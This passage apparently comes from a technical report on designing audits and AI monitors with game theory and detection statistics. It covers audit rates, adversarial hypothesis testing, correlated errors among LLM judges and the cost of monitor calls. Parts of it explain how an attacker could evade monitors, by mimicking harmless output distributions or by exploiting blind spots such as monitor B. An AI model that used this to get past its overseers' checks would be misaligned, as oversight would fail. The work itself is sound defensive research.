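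$$\sum_i n_i \max\left(0,\;1-\frac{v}{h_i}\right)=200.$$

Suppose first that the low band needs no audits. Then

$$50\left(1-\frac{v}{10}\right)+449\left(1-\frac{v}{4}\right)=200,$$

which gives $v\approx2.55$. This is above the low band's harm of 1, so leaving that band unaudited was correct. The audit rates are about 75% in the high band, 36% in the middle band and zero in the low band. The attacker expects to do 2.55 units of harm in either of the top two bands.

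Under the threshold rule, the loss would be zero in the high band and $4\times(1-150/449)\approx2.66$ in the middle band. The better rule moves about 13 audits to the middle band from the high band, which the threshold rule protects more than necessary.

No other rule can guarantee a smaller loss, because the attacker can always cause an average loss of 2.55 units by choosing randomly between the high and middle bands. If the attacker picks the high band 4.3% of the time and the middle band otherwise, the average harm without audits is about 4.26 units. Each audit in either band prevents about 0.0085 units, so 200 audits prevent 1.71 units however the designer divides them between the two bands, leaving 2.55.

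The table repeats the calculation for other levels of harm.

| Possible harm (high, middle, low) | Best audit rates | Worst loss, best rates | Worst loss, threshold rule | Worst loss, uniform 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 2%, 2%, 2% | 9.80 | 10 | 9.80 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 40%, 40%, 0 | 5.99 | 6.66 | 9.80 |
| 10, 4, 4 | 61%, 1.7%, 1.7% | 3.93 | 4 | 9.80 |
| 10, 4, 1 | 75%, 36%, 0 | 2.55 | 2.66 | 9.80 |

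The gain from game theory depends on how much a low score limits the harm. When it doesn't limit the harm at all, the best rule improves on the threshold rule by 2%, and neither offers much protection. The gain reaches 10% in the second row, where a low score makes an attack nearly harmless but a middle score does not. In the last row it is 4%. The worst loss falls from 9.80 to 2.55, mostly because of the limits on harm, which make it safe to concentrate audits on the higher scores.

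These figures assume that the threshold rule draws at random from the middle band. If the attacker could predict which 150 outputs the designer would pick, the worst loss would be 4 instead of 2.66. The equalised rates do worse than the threshold rule when nobody is attacking. They would catch about 8 of the 20 accidental harmful outputs, compared with 9.9.

### Audit rates that follow the attacker's reward

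*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) reaches a similar result in a more general model. The defender can use any rule for classifying behaviour as normal or hostile, and is penalised for false alarms instead of having a fixed budget. The other party is an attacker with some known probability and otherwise an ordinary user, whose behaviour follows a known distribution. An attacker who chooses behaviour $x$ always receives a reward $R(x)$, but loses a fixed amount $k$ if the defender flags it. The defender and attacker move simultaneously.

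They find that the defender must randomise, and needs to do so only among threshold rules that flag behaviour whose reward to the attacker exceeds some level. The reason is that the attacker will use two kinds of behaviour only if they are equally profitable. If $\pi(x)$ is the chance of a flag, then $R(x)-k\,\pi(x)$ must be the same for both, so

$$\pi(x)-\pi(y)=\frac{R(x)-R(y)}{k}.$$

If one kind of attack is worth 6 units more to the attacker than another, and the attacker loses 20 units if detected, the defender flags the more valuable kind 30 percentage points more often.

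The defender is willing to randomise only if the benefit of catching attacks balances the harm from false alarms at each kind of behaviour. Attacks must therefore occur in proportion to normal behaviour within the set of behaviours that reward the attacker most. The likelihood ratio is then the same throughout that set, so ranking by it no longer helps there, and the attacker's reward determines the audit rates instead.

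The game isn't zero-sum, because false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker. But this loss doesn't depend on the attacker's choice, so adding it to the attacker's payoff leaves the attacker's incentives unchanged and turns the game into an equivalent zero-sum one, which is much easier to solve. Dritsoula and colleagues use this equivalence to give an efficient algorithm for finding all the equilibria. The equivalence assumes that the defender gains exactly what a caught attacker loses, and the defender also has to know the attacker's rewards.

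### The dispute over detection software

Firms that use software to detect fraud must decide how sensitive to make it. Many use decision theory: they estimate how common fraud is and choose the setting with the lowest expected cost. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that this treats the attack rate as fixed, although hackers change their behaviour when the firm changes its settings. They extended the argument to fraud in finance, tax and auditing in *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004), and found that firms usually incur lower costs when they use game theory to choose the setting. Settings chosen with decision theory often made the software too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

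In this game, the firm first chooses the software's detection rate, which also determines its false-positive rate. It also chooses how often to investigate flagged and unflagged cases. A user then decides whether to commit fraud. The user gains $g$ from fraud but loses $b$ if investigated, so a caught user ends up with $g-b$. Fraud is unprofitable when the chance of an investigation exceeds $g/b$.

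The three score bands show how both kinds of error arise. Suppose 10,000 users can each commit one fraud, worth 1 unit to them, with a penalty of 2.5 if caught, and can't influence how the fraud scores. A detection rate slightly above 40% deters everyone. Investigating the whole high band catches 40% of frauds, and exceeding that slightly takes almost no extra investigations, so the firm needs about 50 in total. Because everyone is deterred, all of them are false alarms.

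Suppose the firm assumes that 0.2% of users commit fraud whatever it does. If the damage from one fraud equals the cost of 100 investigations, the firm investigates the high and middle bands. That deters everyone, but takes about 500 investigations, ten times as many as necessary. If the damage from one fraud equals the cost of only five investigations, even a high-band case isn't worth investigating at the assumed fraud rate, so the firm investigates nobody and all 10,000 users commit fraud.

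Game theory did better in some of Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's comparisons, but decision theory cost the firm the same or less when both sides moved at the same time and the two methods recommended similar settings. One plausible reason is that a firm using decision theory ignores its opponent's moves, so it acts as if it had committed to its setting, and commitment can be an advantage.

They also acknowledge that game theory requires each user's gains and losses, which are hard to estimate, while decision theory requires only the probability of fraud. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because the fraud rate a firm observes results from its present settings and may change when they do. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, later made the same case about security budgets, which managers tend to treat like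 any other investment.

van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, replied that the fault lay in a naive version of decision analysis. An analyst can draw a decision tree in which each of the firm's options leads to the user's best response to it, with a probability of one. They prove that if the second player has a unique best response to every move, and the game has an equilibrium without randomisation, this kind of tree gives the same answer as game theory.

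In one of their examples, a leading firm earns 20 from product design A and either 30 or 10 from design B, depending on a rival's reply. Once the rival's profit from the reply that earns the leader 30 rises above 15, the leader should switch from A to B, although none of the leader's own payoffs have changed. Similarly, a rise in the value of stolen data could change a company's best audit rule even if the company's own costs stayed the same.

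The equivalence is less useful when both sides move at once and the equilibrium is mixed, as in the ticket-inspection game. A pair of decision trees can represent such an equilibrium if they allow randomisation, but solving the trees one after the other may never reach it, because the solutions can keep switching between always checking and never checking. Van Binsbergen and Marx accept that such cases distinguish game theory from standard decision analysis.

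They also corrected part of the original solution in *Configuration of Detection Software*, which placed the firm's best setting among those at which users strictly prefer honesty. No such setting can be best, because one that brings users slightly closer to indifference between honesty and fraud is always cheaper. In the corrected equilibrium, as in Avenhaus's game with commitment, the firm makes users exactly indifferent and they commit no fraud.

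The correction hardly affects practice. The recommended detection rate is still $g/b$, and the warning against treating the fraud rate as fixed still applies. Van Binsbergen and Marx show that a firm can follow this advice with a decision tree, as long as it moves first and users see what it has done. But to work out the best response, the firm must still estimate the users' gains and penalties, which is the main practical difficulty of game theory.

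### A statistical test inside a game

Statisticians can do much of their work without knowing those gains and penalties, as Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) show with a model of nuclear inspections in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*. An inspector compares the amount of material a plant should contain with the amount measured. Measurement errors cause discrepancies even when nothing is missing. The operator decides whether to divert material and, if so, how to spread the diversion over several accounting periods.

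The inspector's best test depends on how the operator would divert material, which in turn depends on the test. Avenhaus and Zamir take the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ as given and suppose the operator has already decided to break the rules. The two sides then have opposing interests only in whether the inspector detects the diversion, so this inner game is zero-sum. The inspector chooses a test with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, and the operator chooses a diversion plan. The solution gives $\beta(\alpha)$, the lowest probability of a miss that the inspector can guarantee.

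When the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the Neyman–Pearson lemma solves the inner game. The inspector adds up the discrepancies from all periods and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Neither side needs to randomise. If the diverted amount is twice the standard deviation of the total error, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects about 64% of diversions.

The outer game determines the false-alarm rate and the probability of a violation. It has the same structure as Avenhaus's verification game, except that an undetected violation is now worth 1 to the operator and costs the inspector 1. As before, a detected violation costs the operator $b$ and the inspector $a$, and a false alarm costs them $s$ and $r$. The operator is indifferent between complying and violating when

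$$\beta(\alpha)=\frac{b-s\alpha}{1+b}.$$

This condition determines $\alpha$. The violation probability $x$ then has to make the inspector content with that rate:

$$\frac{1}{x}=1-\frac{1-a}{r}\,\beta'(\alpha).$$

The slope $\beta'(\alpha)$ is negative, and its size is the gain in detection probability per unit increase in the false-alarm probability. For a likelihood-ratio test, this equals the likelihood ratio at the cutoff, so stronger evidence at the cutoff means fewer violations. Commitment again eliminates the violations and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged.

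The three score bands show how the inner game affects the outer one. We use the earlier case in which deterrence required a 50% chance of detection, treat an audit as an alarm, and set $(1-a)/r$ to 10.

| What the violator can do | False-alarm rate | Audits per 10,000 harmless outputs | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot influence the score | 2% | 200 | 1.5% |
| Can choose any band | 50% | 5,000 | 9.1% |

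In the second row, the violator can match the score distribution of harmless outputs, so $\beta(\alpha)=1-\alpha$. Avenhaus and Zamir point out that this is the solution for an inspector who has no test and raises alarms at random. The payoffs are the same in both rows, so the difference between them comes entirely from the inner game.

This separation lets statisticians calculate $\beta(\alpha)$ without knowing how much anyone fears a penalty, and those who understand the incentives can then choose a point on the curve. It depends on the model's assumptions that every successful diversion does the same harm and that the time of detection doesn't matter. When harms differ, as in the example with 10, 4 and 1, the two sides also care which violation goes undetected, so the probability of detection no longer fully describes the inner game.

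### Attackers who pay to look normal

An attacker may be able to change how the outputs look, but at a cost, which is a case between the two rows of that table. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, study a defender who sees $n$ observations from one source and then decides whether that source is hostile. This is more like reviewing a user's or an AI agent's whole record than checking one output. A normal source produces independent observations from a known distribution $p$. An attacker chooses a distribution $q$ from a permitted set and incurs a cost $c(q)$. The attacker's payoff is the probability of a miss minus that cost.

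In the Neyman–Pearson version of the game, the defender minimises misses while keeping the false-alarm rate below a fixed limit. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that an equilibrium exists, although the attacker may have to randomise. In every equilibrium, the defender uses the most powerful test of $p$ against the attacker's average behaviour. The test is therefore still a likelihood-ratio test, but its hostile distribution comes from solving the game instead of from past cases.

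Their main result describes what happens as observations accumulate. Let $q^*$ be the cheapest distribution for the attacker. Under some conditions, the probability of a miss in equilibrium falls at the rate

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\log(\text{probability of a miss})=-D(p\,\|\,q^*),\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}.$$

The relative entropy $D$ measures how different two distributions are. The rate is the same as in an ordinary test against an attacker who always uses $q^*$ and never responds. With enough observations, the defender would probably detect any of the permitted distributions, so the attacker gains little by choosing a more expensive one.

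Suppose a monitor flags half of a normal source's outputs and 80% of those from the lowest-cost attack. Then $D$ is about 0.22, and once the record is long, each extra observation reduces the probability of a miss by about 20%. With only one observation, as in the game with three bands, looking normal can still be well worthwhile for the attacker.

One of the conditions is that every permitted distribution is closer, in relative entropy, to the cheapest attack than to normal behaviour. Yasodharan and Loiseau give a numerical example where this condition fails, in a version of the game that counts both misses and false alarms. A normal source produces a certain symbol half the time, and an attacker can choose any rate from 60% to 90%, with 90% the cheapest. The error rate fell by about 3% per observation, rather than the roughly 10% predicted by the formula for that version, because the attacker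 accepted a higher cost to behave more normally. Yasodharan and Loiseau believe that the Neyman–Pearson version also needs the condition, except perhaps in the simplest cases.

If every distribution cost the attacker nothing, the game would be the standard minimax testing problem, in which the defender prepares for the distribution that is hardest to detect. The model excludes this case because it requires exactly one distribution to have the lowest cost. It also requires the defender to know the costs. Yasodharan and Loiseau argue that the defender can estimate them, at least roughly, in applications such as image forensics and biometrics.

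More data helps less when the attacker faces a limit instead of a cost. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) models an attacker who may alter a sequence of observations freely up to a maximum distortion. The defender knows normal behaviour only from a training sample and looks only at how often each symbol occurs. For some hostile sources, which form an "indistinguishability region", the defender cannot make misses rare however many observations there are. The game favours the attacker more when the defender has to learn normal behaviour from a sample than when both sides know it exactly. The region is the same whether the attacker has seen the defender's sample or has a separate one.

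How much a defender gains by anticipating the attacker also depends on the penalty for tampering. In *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) compare a naive detector, which assumes its readings are unaltered, with a strategic one, which allows for tampering. The attacker's penalty rises with the relative entropy between the altered and original distributions. When the penalty is extremely high, the attacker leaves the readings alone and the ordinary Neyman–Pearson test works as usual. At intermediate penalties, the strategic detector does better than the naive one but worse than a detector facing no attacker. When there is no penalty, the naive detector catches nothing. If harm is also rare, the strategic detector catches nothing either, because at equilibrium no reading is suspicious enough to flag within its false-alarm limit.

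## What several monitors add within one budget

So far the designer has had a single monitor. A second one can help catch more harmful outputs, but the gain depends on how the designer combines the readings and whether the monitors make the same mistakes. Monitor calls also use some of the budget, but we can ignore this while working out how much the readings help.

### The joint likelihood ratio

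Suppose monitor A flags 60% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones, while monitor B flags 90% and 2%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to two readings just as it does to one, because we can treat the pair as a single reading. The designer should therefore rank outputs by the joint likelihood ratio:

$$L(x_A,x_B)=\frac{P(x_A,x_B\mid\text{harmful})}{P(x_A,x_B\mid\text{harmless})}.$$

Votes and averages use the same readings, so they can't beat this ranking if the designer knows the joint probabilities.

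The ratio is easy to calculate under conditional independence. This means that, among harmful outputs, a flag from A makes a flag from B no more or less likely, and the same is true among harmless outputs. The separate ratios then multiply. A flag from A has a ratio of 30 and a flag from B has a ratio of 45, so for two flags

$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.02\times0.02}=30\times45=1{,}350.$$

Now suppose B also flags half of A's false alarms, perhaps because both monitors react to the same harmless jargon. Both then flag 1% of harmless outputs instead of 0.04%. If their flags on harmful outputs are still independent, the ratio falls to

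$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.02\times0.5}=\frac{0.54}{0.01}=54.$$

B still flags 2% of harmless outputs overall, so testing each monitor separately would not reveal the problem. The table shows both cases for 10,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful.

| Who flags the output | Harmful | Harmless, if independent | Ratio | Harmless, if false alarms overlap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.8 | 4 | 1,350 | 100 | 54 |
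| B only | 7.2 | 196 | 18 | 100 | 36 |
| A only | 1.2 | 196 | 3.1 | 100 | 6 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 9,585 | 0.04 | 9,681 | 0.04 |

An output with two flags has a 73% chance of being harmful if the errors are independent, but only about 10% if the false alarms overlap.

### Combining the flags

With more than two monitors, it is convenient to add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios. If monitor $i$ has true-positive rate $t_i$ and false-positive rate $f_i$, conditional independence gives

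$$\log L=\sum_{\text{flags}}\log\frac{t_i}{f_i}+\sum_{\text{no flag}}\log\frac{1-t_i}{1-f_i}.$$

Engineers call this weighted vote the Chair–Varshney rule. A flag from B raises the total by 6.1 compared with no flag, and a flag from A raises it by 4.3, so B's vote has about 1.4 times the weight of A's.

Simpler rules are common, but they can make poor use of a good monitor. The next table gives the average number of harmful outputs each rule catches when the designer has 200 audits and breaks ties at random.

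| Rule | Catch, if independent | Catch, if false alarms overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Use B alone | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Audit if either monitor flags | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| Audit only if both flag | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Rank by average score (number of flags) | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| Rank by joint likelihood ratio | 17.4 | 16.8 |

Only the joint ratio does better than B alone. Auditing whatever either monitor flags adds many of A's false alarms to the pool, and the budget is too small to check them all. Requiring both flags leaves much of the budget unused, about 185 audits if the errors are independent. Averaging gives a lone flag from A the same weight as one from B, although B's is about six times stronger in both cases. A simple average would be right if the two monitors were equally accurate and independent.

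At this budget, adding A yields less than one extra catch, and it hardly matters whether the monitors' false alarms overlap. With 15 audits, the designer would catch 1.2 harmful outputs using B alone. Adding A would raise that to 10.8 if its false alarms were independent of B's, because the 15 audits would cover almost exactly the outputs that both monitors flag. If the false alarms overlap, adding A would raise it only to 1.5. Agreement between monitors is therefore most valuable when audits are very scarce, which is also when overlapping false alarms reduce the number of catches most.

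If a weighted vote wrongly assumes independence, adding a monitor can lower the catch. Suppose the designer starts with independent monitors A and B, then adds an exact copy of A and counts it as a third independent monitor. Flags from A and its copy together add 8.6 to the total, while a flag from B adds 6.1, so the designer would audit the outputs that only A and its copy flag before those that only B flags. The average catch from 200 audits would fall from 17.4 to 11.9. The true joint ratio would give the copy no weight.

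### Estimating dependence from few harmful examples

Ten yes-or-no monitors can produce 1,024 patterns of flags. The designer may have only 20 confirmed harmful outputs, which is too few to estimate each pattern's frequency by counting.

Most of the uncertainty about the two-flag ratio for A and B concerns harmless outputs, which are plentiful. Since A flags 60% of harmful outputs and B flags 90%, both must flag between 50% and 60% of them, however their errors are related. Both could flag anywhere from 0% to 2% of harmless outputs. A sample of 1,000 harmless outputs would be expected to contain 0.4 double flags if the errors were independent and 10 if half of A's false alarms were shared. If the sample contains none, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3% and that the two-flag ratio is therefore at least about 167 (50% divided by 0.3%).

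Shared misses are much harder to measure. A might flag every harmful output that B misses, or none of them, so the share of harmful outputs that both monitors miss could be anywhere from zero to 10%. In a sample of 20 harmful outputs, that is between zero and two. If the designer found those 20 by auditing flagged outputs, the sample can't contain any that both monitors missed, and the designer will overestimate the share of harmful outputs that the pair catches.

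Two adjustments make estimates from small samples less erratic. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (MacQueen, Bombardieri and colleagues, 2021), a study of virus scanners, adds two imaginary detections and two imaginary misses to each count. A scanner that has detected one attack out of one then gets an estimated rate of 60% instead of 100%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates the correlations between AI judges' errors from a small set of trusted answers and then shrinks them, which means pulling noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern. The usual version pulls correlations towards zero, which is the risky direction for a designer because agreement between judges looks like stronger evidence when their errors are treated as independent.

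The sample also has to contain enough monitor errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that an estimate of dependence stabilized after about 200 items. The judges were wrong on roughly a third of the items, so 200 items included more than 50 errors by each judge. A monitor with a 2% false-positive rate would have to review about 3,000 harmless outputs to make 60 errors.

### How often language models share mistakes

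Many monitors are now language models, and companies often train them on similar data. The evidence suggests that getting a second opinion from a different developer's model helps less than a designer would hope.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on right answers. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

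In a regression on the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate at which two models agreed on wrong answers, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2 points, while more accurate models agreed on wrong answers considerably more often. A monitor from the same family therefore tends to repeat more of the existing monitor's mistakes, but much of the overlap would remain with a monitor from another company. One pair of models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

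The monitor can also be too similar to the system it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

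In one study, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). So if monitor A belongs to the same family as the AI system under review, a second monitor from that family is likely to share its leniency.

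Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. These results are correlational, so they don't show that changing a model's similarity would change its judgments.

Studies of whole panels from 2026 reach similar conclusions. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three language-reasoning datasets, in which 100 people had labelled every item. The effective number of independent judges is

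$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

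Better voting rules hardly helped. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the result to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from agreement between judges without using the right answers, lowered it to 70.7%. The method assumes conditional independence, so it can rate judges as accurate when they share errors. Some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable answers, since people disagreed on many of the items. But the panel was worth only about 2.0 judges on a different test with definite right answers.

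In Kohli's study, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family (about 0.44) than between other pairs (about 0.39). Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

Hossain and colleagues tested a panel of ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompting methods each, on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but its error correlation was 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Among frontier models, errors were about as correlated between models from different providers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40).

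Among the small models, pairs from the same family had more similar errors on one dataset and less similar errors on another. Retraining the same model with a different random seed raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11, so a retrained copy of a monitor is a poor choice for a second monitor. The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between frontier models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, but the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel.

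In the example with A and B, when B flags half of A's false alarms, the correlation between their false alarms is 0.49, well within the range found for frontier judges. The table changes only this correlation and keeps the monitors' accuracy fixed.

| Error correlation | Judges with a similar correlation | Ratio for two flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (independence) | 1,350 |
| 0.07 | Frontier and small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 305 |
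| 0.39 | Different families (Kohli) | 67 |
| 0.44 | Same family (Kohli) | 60 |
| 0.56 | GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 47 |

These ratios are rough because the studies combined all kinds of errors on tasks where mistakes were common, and rare false alarms may overlap more or less than those errors did. Still, assuming that the monitors' errors are independent would probably overstate the evidence far more than choosing a monitor from the wrong family would weaken it.

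Auditing the items on which monitors disagree can catch most of the majority's errors, but there may be too many disagreements to check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. At least one model was therefore right on about 90% of the questions that the majority got wrong, and an auditor who checked every disagreement would have found those errors. In Kohli's main dataset, the judges disagreed on 68% of the items, which contained about 90% of the majority's errors. Auditing a random disagreement was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to find a majority error as auditing a random item.

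### Screening with teams of tools

The joint likelihood ratio is based on past harmful outputs, but an attacker may choose attacks that the monitors detect poorly. Airport security has the same problem, and each screening tool can also handle only a limited number of passengers.

Brown and colleagues introduced threat screening games in 2016 to plan this kind of screening. Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe the model. It groups passengers into categories by flight and risk level. The attacker chooses the flight but can't choose the risk level that the airport assigns. Tools such as X-ray machines and metal detectors work in teams, and each team has a known chance of detecting an attacker. Every passenger must go through some team, and no tool can exceed its capacity. If the airport sends $x_{ij}$ of the $N_j$ passengers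 in category $j$ to team $i$, which detects a share $E_i$ of attackers, the chance of detection in that category is

$$\sum_i E_i\,\frac{x_{ij}}{N_j}.$$

In one example, two flights have 100 passengers each. A metal detector catches half of attackers, while a metal detector and an X-ray machine together catch 90%. The X-ray machine can handle only 80 passengers. An undetected attack causes 10 units of harm on one flight and 5 on the other. If all 80 X-rays go to the more dangerous flight, the attacker chooses the other and causes an average of 2.5 units of harm. The best plan randomly selects about 68 passengers from the more dangerous flight and 12 from the other for X-rays. An attack on either flight then causes about 2.27 units of harm on average.

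As with the specialist auditors, the plan must correspond to a lottery over real assignments, which is difficult to arrange when several teams share a tool. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding a plan guaranteed to be close to optimal is computationally hard in the worst case. In their experiments, however, a faster approximate method lost less than 1.5% of the solution's value. It handled up to 280 flights, compared with 110 for an earlier method and the about 220 that can leave Atlanta in an hour.

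The model also assumed at first that passengers arrive at a convenient rate, but real passengers arrive in bursts. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) assigns each passenger to a screening team on arrival, taking the current queues into account. In its model, a team's effectiveness depends on the attack method, such as a knife or a gun, and the policy must keep the risk from every method below a fixed limit. In simulations, the policy reduced average delays by 25% without increasing the risk. An AI company with a slow, accurate monitor could use a similar limit so that its checks on one kind of harm don't weaken during a busy hour.

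Xu (2016) reports in *The Mysteries of Security Games* that the US Transportation Security Administration has tested models of this kind for passenger screening. But the improvements in speed and delay come from simulated airports, so they don't show how well the plans would stop real attackers.

### Choosing among malware scanners

MacQueen and colleagues studied a more direct choice between monitors. In their model, an organisation can run at most a fixed number of malware scanners, and an attacker who knows the probabilities with which it selects them chooses which software vulnerability to exploit. Their data came from VirusTotal, a service that runs many scanners on suspicious files, and covered 86 scanners and more than 30,000 malicious files. The exploited vulnerability was named for 3,515 of those files.

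An attack succeeds if none of the selected scanners flags the file. MacQueen and colleagues counted how often each set of scanners detected each vulnerability instead of multiplying the individual miss rates, which mattered because many scanners were closely related. An earlier study of VirusTotal had found six scanners that gave nearly identical labels on 98% of its data. The organisation loses more from severe attacks, and it also loses from false alarms, which become more common as it runs more scanners.

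The researchers calculated the best fixed set and the best random choice among sets. A loss of zero would be perfect.

| Most scanners allowed | Loss from the best fixed set | Loss from the best random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.53 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 2.59 | 2.27 |

Choosing one scanner at random did better than always running the same four. F-Secure was the best single scanner to run every time, but the best random plan used it only 2% of the time and chose ZoneAlarm 62% of the time. Sets of scanners chosen for their detection rates or payoffs on past data generally did much worse, because the simulated attacker exploited whatever they missed.

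The best random plan can't do worse than a fixed one in this model, since it could run the same set every time. The useful result is therefore the size of the gap, which depends on how well the model describes real attackers. The researchers treated a high "exploitability" score as a sign that an attack was difficult, but in the standard scoring system it normally means the attack is easy. However, the random plan was still the best when they ignored the attacker's costs. A more serious limitation is that the model can include only known vulnerabilities, so the losses it calculates don't cover new kinds of attack.

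### When the most accurate set is the wrong one

An example shows why past accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 95% of past attacks were type X and 5% type Y. Both types do equal harm, all monitors have the same false-positive rate, and the designer can audit every flag. Within each type, the monitors miss attacks independently.

| Monitors | Type X caught | Type Y caught | Past attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
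| C | 90% | 0% | 86% |
| D | 80% | 0% | 76% |
| E | 20% | 70% | 23% |
| C and D | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| C and E | 92% | 70% | 91% |

If the designer can run two monitors, the pair that catches the most past attacks is C and D. But neither detects type Y attacks, so an attacker who knows the designer is using this pair will switch to type Y. C and E catch slightly fewer past attacks but at least 70% of either type, so E is worth including even though it is by far the least accurate monitor on past data.

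Monitor C catches more past attacks than any other single monitor, but it misses all attacks of type Y. If the designer can run only one monitor, always using E guarantees a 20% chance of detection. Choosing C 36% of the time and E 64% of the time raises the guarantee to 45% for both types. If the designer can run two monitors, randomising is unnecessary because C and E together already detect type Y as often as any combination can.

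The same problem affects the joint likelihood ratio for A and B. With 200 audits and independent errors, the designer audits every output with two flags and most of those flagged only by B. An attacker who can always evade B will never face an audit, even if A flags the output. The designer could move 50 audits to outputs that only A flags. This would catch about 1.5 fewer harmful outputs on average if they behave as before, but an attack that always evades B would then face about a 15% chance of an audit.

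## When a monitor call is worth more than an audit

If monitor calls were free, the designer could run A and B on all 10,000 outputs and catch 17.4 of the 20 harmful ones with 200 audits. Calls usually cost something, so suppose an audit costs 1 unit, a call to A costs 0.005, and a call to B costs 0.05. Running both monitors on every output would then cost 550 units, nearly three times the 200-unit budget. The designer has to choose which outputs to run each monitor on, and every call leaves less money for audits.

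### The marginal rule

Take a group of outputs in which a share $p$ is harmful. Auditing one of them costs one unit and catches $p$ harmful outputs on average. Alternatively, the designer can run a monitor on the output and audit it only if the monitor flags it. If a call costs $c$, and the monitor has true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, the average cost is $c$ for the call plus $pt+(1-p)f$ for the audit that may follow. The average catch is $pt$, so each unit of budget catches

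$$\frac{pt}{c+pt+(1-p)f}.$$

The call is the better choice when this is larger than $p$. Dividing both sides by $p$ and rearranging gives

$$c<(1-p)(t-f).$$

The difference $t-f$ measures how well the monitor separates harmful outputs from harmless ones. If it flags both equally often, a call has no value. The factor $1-p$ appears because a call saves money by avoiding audits of harmless outputs, so it can't save much in a group where most outputs are harmful.

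At a base rate of 0.2%, a call to A is worth up to 0.58 units and a call to B up to 0.88. Both calls cost far less than that, so calling either monitor is easily better than auditing directly. When harm is rare, the harder decisions are usually which monitor to call and what to do after it responds.

The rule assumes that the budget is too small to audit everything, that audits are accurate, and that the group is large enough not to run out. The last assumption can easily fail. A and B together flag about 15 outputs, of which 73% are harmful. Suppose a third monitor has the same accuracy as B, uses the same budget per call, and makes independent errors. Under the rule, a call is worth up to 0.24 units here, well above the 0.05 units it uses. But auditing all these outputs takes 14.8 units and catches 10.8 harmful ones, while calling the third monitor first takes 10.5 units and catches 9.7.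 Calling the monitor saves about four units but catches about one fewer harmful output. No outputs of this kind are left to audit with the saved units, and spending them elsewhere would catch only about 0.05 harmful outputs.

For a group that can run out, the designer needs to know $\lambda$, the number of harmful outputs that one unit would catch in its best alternative use. Calling the monitor before auditing is worthwhile if

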